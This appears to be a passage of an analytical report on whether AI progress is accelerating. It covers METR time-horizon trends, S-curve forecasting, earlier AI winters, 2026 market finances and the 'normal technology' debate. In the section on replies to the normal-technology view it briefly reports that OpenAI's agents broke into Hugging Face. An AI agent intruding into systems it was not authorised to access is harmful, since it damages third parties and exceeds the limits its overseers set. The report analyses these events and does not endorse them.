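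Two separate straight lines predicted those three best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. (Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.) Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. That pattern is a change from one steady pace to a faster one, but several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration.

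The fourth measure, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a speed-up.

A plausible reason to expect a single step is that reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but not once it used a large part. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 from its new rate of about tenfold a year. By November 2026 growth hadn't slowed, but it hadn't clearly sped up either. The doubling time was 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

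Another check is to compare the latest reading with the horizon each kind of growth would have produced. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. After a year, a seven-month doubling time would give 16 hours and a four-month one would give 40. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the result would be about 53 hours. The latest reading, a working week, is around 40 hours, so the old seven-month trend no longer fits. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. But METR's error bars are too wide to distinguish 40 hours from 53, and the latest reading used different tasks from those used for Opus 4.5.

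The strongest evidence of a newer acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if this speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra also points out that because new ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain the doubled pace. AI's contribution may therefore be growing even when the rate of progress is steady.

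The doubled pace doesn't fit easily with the time horizons. If both measures tracked the same thing, the doubling time should have halved to about two months, but it is 3.6 months. The two could still be compatible, because the finding about Anthropic includes unreleased models, whereas the chart covers public models from every company, and a trend line fitted over several years would hide a recent change. So far, the doubling has been measured at one company over a single year, and most of the supporting evidence is redacted.

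Tom Davidson, who helped estimate the returns to research, similarly considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still begin to matter later.

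### The trouble with the ruler

All of this assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. The same models can follow a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an exponential on METR's chart, so whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the chart.

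*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that this problem arises in practice. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 minutes to 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. The best models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid doublings in those years probably came from how horizons are measured. Most of the 22-fold rise in Anthropic's example also lies in that range, which makes it less impressive. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty again rises regularly with length, and horizons have kept growing quickly there, which suggests that the speed-up since 2023 was at least partly real.

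A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. Naam converted test scores into METR's units and got a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

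The size of this gap is little evidence about acceleration, because a measure that is always too high by the same factor still gives the right doubling time. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend, matters more. That finding covers only four months at one company, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would hold the figure down. But METR has also found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The fast doublings were measured on work with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that messier work follows the same curve.

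### Why an S-curve hides until late

Every growth process in the physical world eventually stops, but the end is hard to predict because growth that follows an S-curve shows almost no early signs of slowing.

The standard S-curve is the logistic. Let *K* be the ceiling and let *x* be a quantity that grows exponentially. The logistic curve is

*L* = *K* × *x*/(1 + *x*)

While *x* is small, *L* is almost equal to *K* × *x*, which is the matching exponential. Dividing one by the other gives

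*L*/(*K* × *x*) = 1/(1 + *x*) = 1 − *L*/*K*

So the percentage by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If the time horizon had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the exponential would be at 111 hours when the logistic curve reached 100, a shortfall of 10%. When the logistic curve reached 500 hours, the exponential would be at 1,000, a shortfall of 50%.

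A 10% shortfall would be too small to see in METR's data. Even the twofold shortfall at the halfway point would fit inside the error bar for Opus 4.6. Noticing the bend would take several readings in a row, and there might not be much time to collect them, because a horizon that starts out growing tenfold a year would go from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths in under two years.

Anthropic includes a stalled trend among its possible futures but thinks it unlikely, because "we have not yet seen that curve bend." That is true, but it is weak evidence against a stall, since nobody would have seen a bend yet if AI were a tenth of the way to its ceiling. The fact that all exponentials end is equally weak evidence for one, since this exponential could end at twice today's level or a million times it. METR declines to fit a logistic because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve,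 tiny changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

A flattening test score doesn't show that progress is slowing if models are already close to the maximum score, as they are on the MMLU exam. Scores on CORE-Bench, which has a model reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later, so they also have little room left to rise.

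### A forecast from stacked S-curves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, nonetheless predict when the present growth will end. They fit a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology, to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The three waves are centred on about 1957, 1993 and 2024, and eventually add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems respectively. They conclude that AI was developing fastest in about 2024, that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

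Their curve fits the data almost perfectly, and much better than a single exponential, but it is a sum of three logistic curves with ten adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. For the total number of systems, a formula called the log-periodic power law does nearly as well on three of their four measures of fit, though its average percentage error is more than four times as large. Economists have used this formula to model stock-market bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. If two such different formulas can both fit past data closely, a close fit is a poor reason to trust either one's forecast.

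The ceiling is also uncertain. When Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two, the ceilings for the current wave added up to about 1,190 systems, far below the 1,665 they got by fitting all systems together. Some systems may belong to none of the three groups, but a gap of about 475 is large to explain that way. The model is also a sum of logistic curves, which always flattens eventually, so it would have predicted a plateau whatever the data.

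The biggest problem is that they counted notable systems rather than measuring ability. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra would each add one to the count, so it could level off while the systems kept improving. A second data set, the number of AI papers, has the same defect. The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't refute their forecast, because the forecast wasn't about ability.

The idea of stacked S-curves is still a good one, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models started a new, steeper line. But it isn't evidence against acceleration. In Jin and colleagues' own figures, the second wave was 4 times the size of the first and the third was 26 times the size of the second, with 36 and 31 years between their midpoints. Taken at face value, the stack has been growing faster than exponentially.

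### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. As OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

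OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, can all be satisfied at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method must take time that grows exponentially with *n*, and many results in computer science relied on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

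These results contradict the claims that AI progress had stalled by 2025 and that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. Jin and colleagues, for example, wrote that such models "only mechanically summarize knowledge from massive data samples", but there was no existing proof of the local smoothing conjecture to summarise.

The results don't overturn predictions of a plateau in the 2030s, and they are weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem. Steady growth can also produce a sudden run of successes. Suppose a model's mathematical ability doubles every four months, and three famous problems require ability levels of 100, 110 and 120. The model fails at all three for years, then solves them within about a month of each other, even though its doubling time never changed.

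An explosion would also require these results to help build better AI. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and none of these proofs makes that faster. The stronger connection is indirect, because finding new algorithms is part of AI research, and a model that can find one for 3-SAT may well find one that reduces the compute needed for training. Acceleration would then show up as such improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals.

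Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because people had chosen and stated these problems long before and a computer can check a proof. Designing a good test of AI is much closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory than proving the Riemann hypothesis is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of this kind, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

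### Falling costs

The cost for AI to reach a given test score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

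That example, a 750-fold fall in eighteen months, is far from typical, since the general rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold over the same period. At the general rate, the cost halves roughly every 3.2 months. That is fast, but the fall is accelerating only if the halving time is shrinking.

The estimate also describes the price of an ability that AI already has, and that price can fall quickly even if the best models stop improving. The falling price does matter for self-improvement, because a company with the same budget could run 13 times as many AI researchers a year later. But they would be no better than last year's, and if experiments are the bottleneck, most of them would be idle because there wouldn't be enough chips to run their experiments.

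## Comparing the present boom with earlier AI winters

AI lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. People who think the present boom is one more cycle argue that both collapses followed the same pattern. Researchers solved a small version of a hard problem and promised to solve the full version within a few years. Governments and investors funded the work, then withdrew their support when the method failed on the full version. If the pattern holds, language models are another limited success and will not lead to the promised singularity.

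The term "AI winter" comes from a panel discussion in 1984, in the middle of the second boom. Roger Schank and other researchers who remembered the first collapse warned of a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, sponsors would cut grants, and serious research would end. The second winter began about three years later.

### The first winter

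In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist in charge, thought computers might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. The American government wanted to read Soviet research and spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

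Adding more words and rules didn't solve the problem. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. People know that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary gives a program both meanings of "pen" but not the usual sizes of boxes and pens. The program would need countless facts of this kind, and nobody knew how to supply them.

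In 1966 a government committee of seven scientists, known as ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee wanted more basic research on language, but the government mostly cut funding instead. Work on machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*.

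Neural networks had a similar fate. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a simple network called the perceptron to walk, talk, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network cannot learn some simple tasks, however long it trains.

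The best-known example is answering yes when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so the threshold *t* can't be negative. With one switch on, the answer must be yes, so each weight must be larger than *t*. Their sum is then larger than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both switches are on.

An extra layer between the inputs and the output removes this limit, but in 1969 there was no widely known way to train one. Most researchers and sponsors dropped neural networks, the approach that later led to today's language models.

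The British government asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans to check and 10 billion ten-step plans, so a method that works on a toy problem can be useless on a real one. Britain then ended its support for AI research at most universities.

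American researchers lost funding too. In 1969 Congress told DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund only work with a direct military use. DARPA's speech-understanding programme, which cost about $3 million a year, ended in 1976 and had no successor.

### The second winter

The boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. One called XCON chose the parts for each computer the Digital Equipment Corporation sold, and the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Vendors promised to encode the knowledge of doctors, geologists and bankers in the same way.

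The programs had no common sense outside their rules. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that would diagnose measles when told about a rusty car. The rules were also expensive to maintain. XCON had thousands of them, and its staff had to change about half every year.

Many companies ran expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations and desktop computers could run the same programs for less. Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988.

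Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. It spent more than $400 million over ten years. The project built machines that ran logical rules in parallel, but companies didn't want them, partly because ordinary processors were improving quickly. In the United States, DARPA cut its AI funding deeply from 1987.

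Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, told an interviewer that AI winters came "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". That explains the decline of expert systems, but not of Lisp machines, which did what their makers claimed and lost to cheaper computers. Similarly, if a new algorithm let cheap chips do the work of today's data centres, the owners of those data centres could be ruined while AI became more common.

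### Forecasts that failed

Researchers have also predicted dates for human-level AI and missed them. The first two forecasts below come from Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) and Minsky's *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). Life magazine quoted Minsky making the third in 1970, though he later disputed the quotation. Elon Musk's forecast is from a report in Popular Science. Geoffrey Hinton made his at a conference in Toronto in 2016, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025.

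| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines capable "of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Still not met |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | A generation, so about 1997 | By 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but not hold a conversation |
| Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
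| Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous car on the roads | 2018 | Missed; Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Missed; hospitals still train and hire them |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for software as a whole; more than 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |

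A larger count, in 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), covers 239 public promises about AI made over seventy years, each with a target year. Companies and researchers kept only about 10% of them on time. For half of those still unmet, at least 3.7 times the promised time had already passed. Self-driving cars account for 95 of the promises, only 6 of which were kept, but the rate for the others was still only about one in eight.

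### How much a record of failure should count

If one in ten such promises comes true on time, 10% is a sensible starting probability for a new one. A test result that is nine times as likely if the promise is on track as it is if the promise is going to fail would raise that probability to 50%. The record is therefore a reason to ask for strong evidence, but not to ignore that evidence when it arrives.

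The base rate also depends on who makes the forecast. A company raising money has a reason to name an early date, and the same study calls optimistic timetables a financing tool. This is a good reason to discount Altman's "eve of the singularity", but a weaker reason to discount METR, which sells no models and whose staff have recently erred in the other direction. Cotra, for example, underestimated the time horizons of 2026.

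A prediction can be wrong about timing but right about what machines can do. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later, and AI has now proved important new theorems.

There is also a logical problem with counting failures. If machines that can do any human work arrive in 2030, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it will have if they never arrive. So the failures are poor evidence for "never". One can put a rough number on this with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that haven't happened yet. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule gives the probability that it happens in the next *m* years as

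*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

AI has existed as a field for seventy years, so *n* = 70. For the next decade, *m* = 10, and the probability is 10/81, or about 12%. This calculation ignores how the technology works and treats 2026 as no more promising than 1974. Even so, the result is too low to support a confident prediction but much too high to dismiss.

### Three events that people call winters

The 1984 warning described one chain reaction, but its parts can happen separately. In a *financial bust*, investors lose money and stop lending. In a *stall in research*, the methods stop improving. In *public disillusion*, sponsors, customers or voters stop believing in the technology or turn against it.

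The dot-com crash was a severe financial bust, but it did not stall the internet's development. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, rose about 86% in 1999, and annual American investment in telecoms equipment went from $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, according to 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026). Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq lost 78%. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. Investors had overvalued internet companies but were right that the internet would grow. The number of people using it rose from around 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, and engineers went on improving it.

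| Episode | Financial bust | Stall in research | Public disillusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI winter | Hardly, since governments had paid for most of it | Yes, in translation and neural networks | Yes, among sponsors |
| Second AI winter | Yes, but in a small industry | Yes, in expert systems | Yes, among sponsors and customers |
| Dot-com crash | Yes | No | Mostly about the shares |
| AI in 2026 | Partly | No sign of one | Partly, and much of it for new reasons |

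Even the second AI winter stopped only part of the field. In 1986, a year before the Lisp machine market collapsed, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training multi-layer networks that researchers had lacked in 1969. Someone judging AI in 1988 by the companies selling it would have missed the most important line of research.

### The finances of the 2026 boom

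AI shares have already fallen sharply once. Between October 6 and November 20, the chip maker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq lost 17.9% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). By December 1, Nvidia had recovered to about 34% below its peak, and the S&P 500 was within 5.3% of its record (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, 2026). Some of Nvidia's fall came from a scandal involving its chief executive, and the company had just raised its 2027 revenue forecast because of demand for its chips.

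Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compares the 2026 sell-off with the dot-com crash of 2000. Intel ended 2000 60% below its high and was down 64% in November 2026. For Nvidia the figures are 62% and 48%, and for Cisco 52% and 30%. The resemblance is striking, but it comes from a handful of companies, and Intel has had troubles of its own. The Nasdaq ended 2000 about 51% below its peak, nearly three times its fall in 2026. The dot-com crash also led to a recession, as Mackintosh points out, but this sell-off so far has not.

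OpenAI's accounts contain evidence for both sides. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in one quarter, but 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) calculates that the loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger loss of $13.5 billion for the same quarter, which includes $2.6 billion of pay in shares that the adjusted figure leaves out.

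Since then growth seems to have stopped. At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, and OpenAI won't explain how it calculates the figure. If the figure is accurate, fourth-quarter revenue at that rate would be $12.5 billion, still 25% more than in the third quarter.

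OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at this rate. The company is also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Its two flat months show how much its plans depend on continued growth, but they don't show that demand for AI has stopped growing, because OpenAI is only one company and was losing business to Anthropic and Google.

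### Borrowed money

The dot-com companies mostly raised money by selling shares. Much of the money in this boom comes from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other large companies whose older businesses are very profitable, and 凤凰网 argues that these profits would soften a downturn. That argument is less reassuring now that the companies also borrow to build data centres. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

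In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker would then report $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer had paid for anything. If the AI company failed, the chip maker would lose both its investment and its customer. The International Monetary Fund counted fourteen circular deals in October, according to 凤凰网.

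The investor Ruchir Sharma expects rising interest rates to end the boom. *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises an essay in which Sharma accepts that the technology is real but thinks the investment is fragile, because companies that rely on borrowing can't keep expanding when interest rates rise. The ten-year US Treasury yield was 5.05% on December 1. Sharma could be right about the danger without being able to say when the boom will end, and a warning without a date is hard to prove wrong. 虎嗅网 reports that central banks, international bodies and investment firms published 58 warnings of an AI bubble in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous ten years.

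The same study found that investors have often abandoned one kind of AI for another without leaving the field, which is a reason for calm. Funding for office automation fell 86% in two years and funding for computer vision 67%, but private investment in AI as a whole never stayed at half its previous level for long. These figures cover only private investment, so they miss the first winter, when most funding was public. Shifting money between kinds of AI also offers less protection now that two companies account for 49% of the total valuation.

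A bust could still cause a stall. If AI research depends on ever more experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, progress would slow when companies could no longer borrow to buy chips. After the dot-com crash, buyers bought fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades. Chips would also survive a bust, but they go out of date within a few years.

### The slowdown that people predicted in 2025

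In the 1960s and 1980s, the technology disappointed people before or while funding fell. In 2026, by contrast, share prices fell while AI was completing longer and longer tasks and proving famous conjectures. The Bank of England reports that frontier AI capabilities "have continued to grow" since July.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed users who had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That month, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" He argued that training ever larger models no longer produced the gains it once had, and that companies were now refining existing models, which would bring only gradual improvement.

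The predicted slowdown didn't happen. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the best models had a time horizon roughly 17 times as long as GPT-5's. METR changed its tasks during that period, but no reasonable correction for the change would show a plateau.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. That prediction is still open, because models have since improved through new kinds of training as well as scale, and they still can't do everything a person can.

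Even two critics of AI hype objected to the pessimism about GPT-5. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in April 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", and their essay became more popular after GPT-5's release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they call this "strange" and ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one product changes their view of where AI is going. They were right, and the point also applies to GPT-6.2. Early testers disliked some aspects of that model too, and Forlini reports that its reception is partly to blame for OpenAI's flat revenue, but this is very little evidence about AI in general.

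### Disillusion of a new kind

In the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors and customers turned away from AI because it didn't work. Investors in 2026 have a similar worry that AI won't earn enough to justify its cost, but customers haven't turned away. Forty years ago the whole AI industry was selling a few thousand machines, whereas Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

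Voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, Bomey reports. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall in AI shares early that month to these votes. Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, or because they fear that AI works well enough to take their job. Such opposition could slow AI by limiting construction, but it isn't evidence that the technology has failed.

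### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is better than the prediction of another winter, because it doesn't require AI to stop improving. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They reject the picture of AI as "a separate species", and therefore also the claims that AI is a new life form and that it is approaching a singularity.

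They separate several stages that people tend to run together. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as the example:

1. **Invention** produces new methods, such as language models.
2. **Innovation** turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Early adoption** is when individuals use the products, for instance to write simple apps.
4. **Adaptation** is when people and institutions reorganise around the technology. Software that everyone customises for themselves would be an example.

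Tests such as METR's measure the first stage, but the economy changes mainly in the last stage, which moves at its own speed. Early electric factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, changes that no improvement in the motor could have brought about overnight.

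Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind ability by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars show why. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2018 that human interventions would have to fall by more than 60% a year for cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s, but the actual fall was 20% in some years and less in others. A tenfold improvement takes two and a half years at 60% a year and ten years at 20%. People may therefore not allow a car to drive alone until many years after it can drive almost anywhere.

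They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A technology can reach a billion people quickly and still take a long time to change most of their jobs. This fits the software studies, in which AI greatly increased the amount of code but had a much smaller effect on the number of releases.

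Their later writing narrows the claim. In November 2025, they published a list of points on which they agreed with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. Both sides accepted that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This is a large concession. The thesis partly assumes that an intelligence explosion isn't near, so it can't be used to show that one won't happen.

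### Replies to the normal-technology view

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects to the name because the view allows for systems with abilities close to a person's, which are hard to call normal. That's fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how a technology spreads and who controls it, and their argument doesn't depend on the word. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. They probably would, but that isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

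A more substantial objection is that AI spreads faster than electricity did. Nobody has to wire a house to use a chatbot, and employees often start using one before their employer has a policy. Sharma, a critic of the boom, thinks AI has spread faster and further than any technology since the Industrial Revolution, but he also expects productivity gains to take decades. His position is consistent, because fast early adoption doesn't guarantee fast adaptation, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

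The most important objection is that recursive self-improvement needs very little adoption. Hospitals, courts and schools could ignore AI while one company used it to build better AI. AI companies also adopt their own products faster than anyone else, have few rules to slow them down and can reorganise their work in weeks. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months, far faster than the electric motor was adopted.

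Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't learn everything inside a laboratory. A program can master chess by playing against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn in real traffic, and safety limits how quickly companies can put it there. If most valuable skills are like driving, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians long before it produced superhuman doctors or managers. The evidence so far fits this quite well, since AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer.

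But AI research is largely programming and mathematics, so it may be closer to chess than to driving. Some harms also don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but useless in a hospital could do great damage and still be a normal technology by every economic measure.

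## Setting the criteria in advance and updating on them

Nine days after Altman announced the singularity in July 2026, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that two South African experts agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed on whether it had been met. This can easily happen when a test has no threshold. Two doctors who agree that a fever is a sign of infection can still disagree about whether a patient at 37.6°C has a fever if they haven't already agreed on a cutoff.

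Other people used different tests. The University of Sydney's experts looked for AI that improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and concluded that the singularity had not arrived. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined it as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. Romano, the Technion computer scientist, told the newspaper that it might have come, because models could solve mathematical problems that people couldn't. But a pocket calculator would partly meet the newspaper's definition, since calculators are better than people at arithmetic. The psychologist Gary Marcus insists in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that we aren't there yet "no matter how you slice it", but the answer does depend on the definition.

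There may also be no unmistakable moment when the singularity arrives. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything still seems the same to someone who has just crossed the point of no return.

### Why the threshold has to come first

People who choose a threshold after seeing the evidence can nearly always get the answer they expected. If someone follows ten independent measures of AI progress, and in an ordinary boom each has a 10% chance of a misleading spurt in a given year, the chance that at least one spurts that year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Someone who reports only the most exciting measure will therefore usually report an acceleration. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by deciding, each time AI passes a test, that the real test was something else. For example, beating the world chess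 champion seemed to require general intelligence until a computer did it.

Companies can also change their criteria midway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for extra safeguards, after its Astra model had come close to the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. There may have been good reasons for this, but a company that changes its criteria while its own model is being judged by them should expect some suspicion, even if the new criteria are stricter.

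### Four observations that would tell the views apart

A useful criterion is one that would give different readings in a self-reinforcing takeoff and an ordinary boom. Rising investment is a poor criterion because we would expect it in both cases. The four below are better. Their thresholds are judgement calls, and readers can use different ones if they write them down in advance.

| What to measure | Threshold | Takeoff | Ordinary boom | Who could measure it | How it could mislead |
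|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 2.4 months or less in the second half of 2027 | About 1.9 months | 3.6 months or longer | METR | New tasks can change the trend |
| Software progress with compute held fixed | The third doubling of efficiency takes under 80% as long as the first | About 70% | 100% or more | AI companies, by experiment | Easy improvements may come first |
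| Research decisions made without people | AI alone allocates half of a company's research compute | Over half, and rising | Under a tenth | Outside evaluators working inside the company | A person who approves everything seems to be deciding |
| Growth in output per hour worked | Over 5% a year, two years running | Over 5%, perhaps after a long delay | 1% to 3% | National statistics offices | A recession can raise it |

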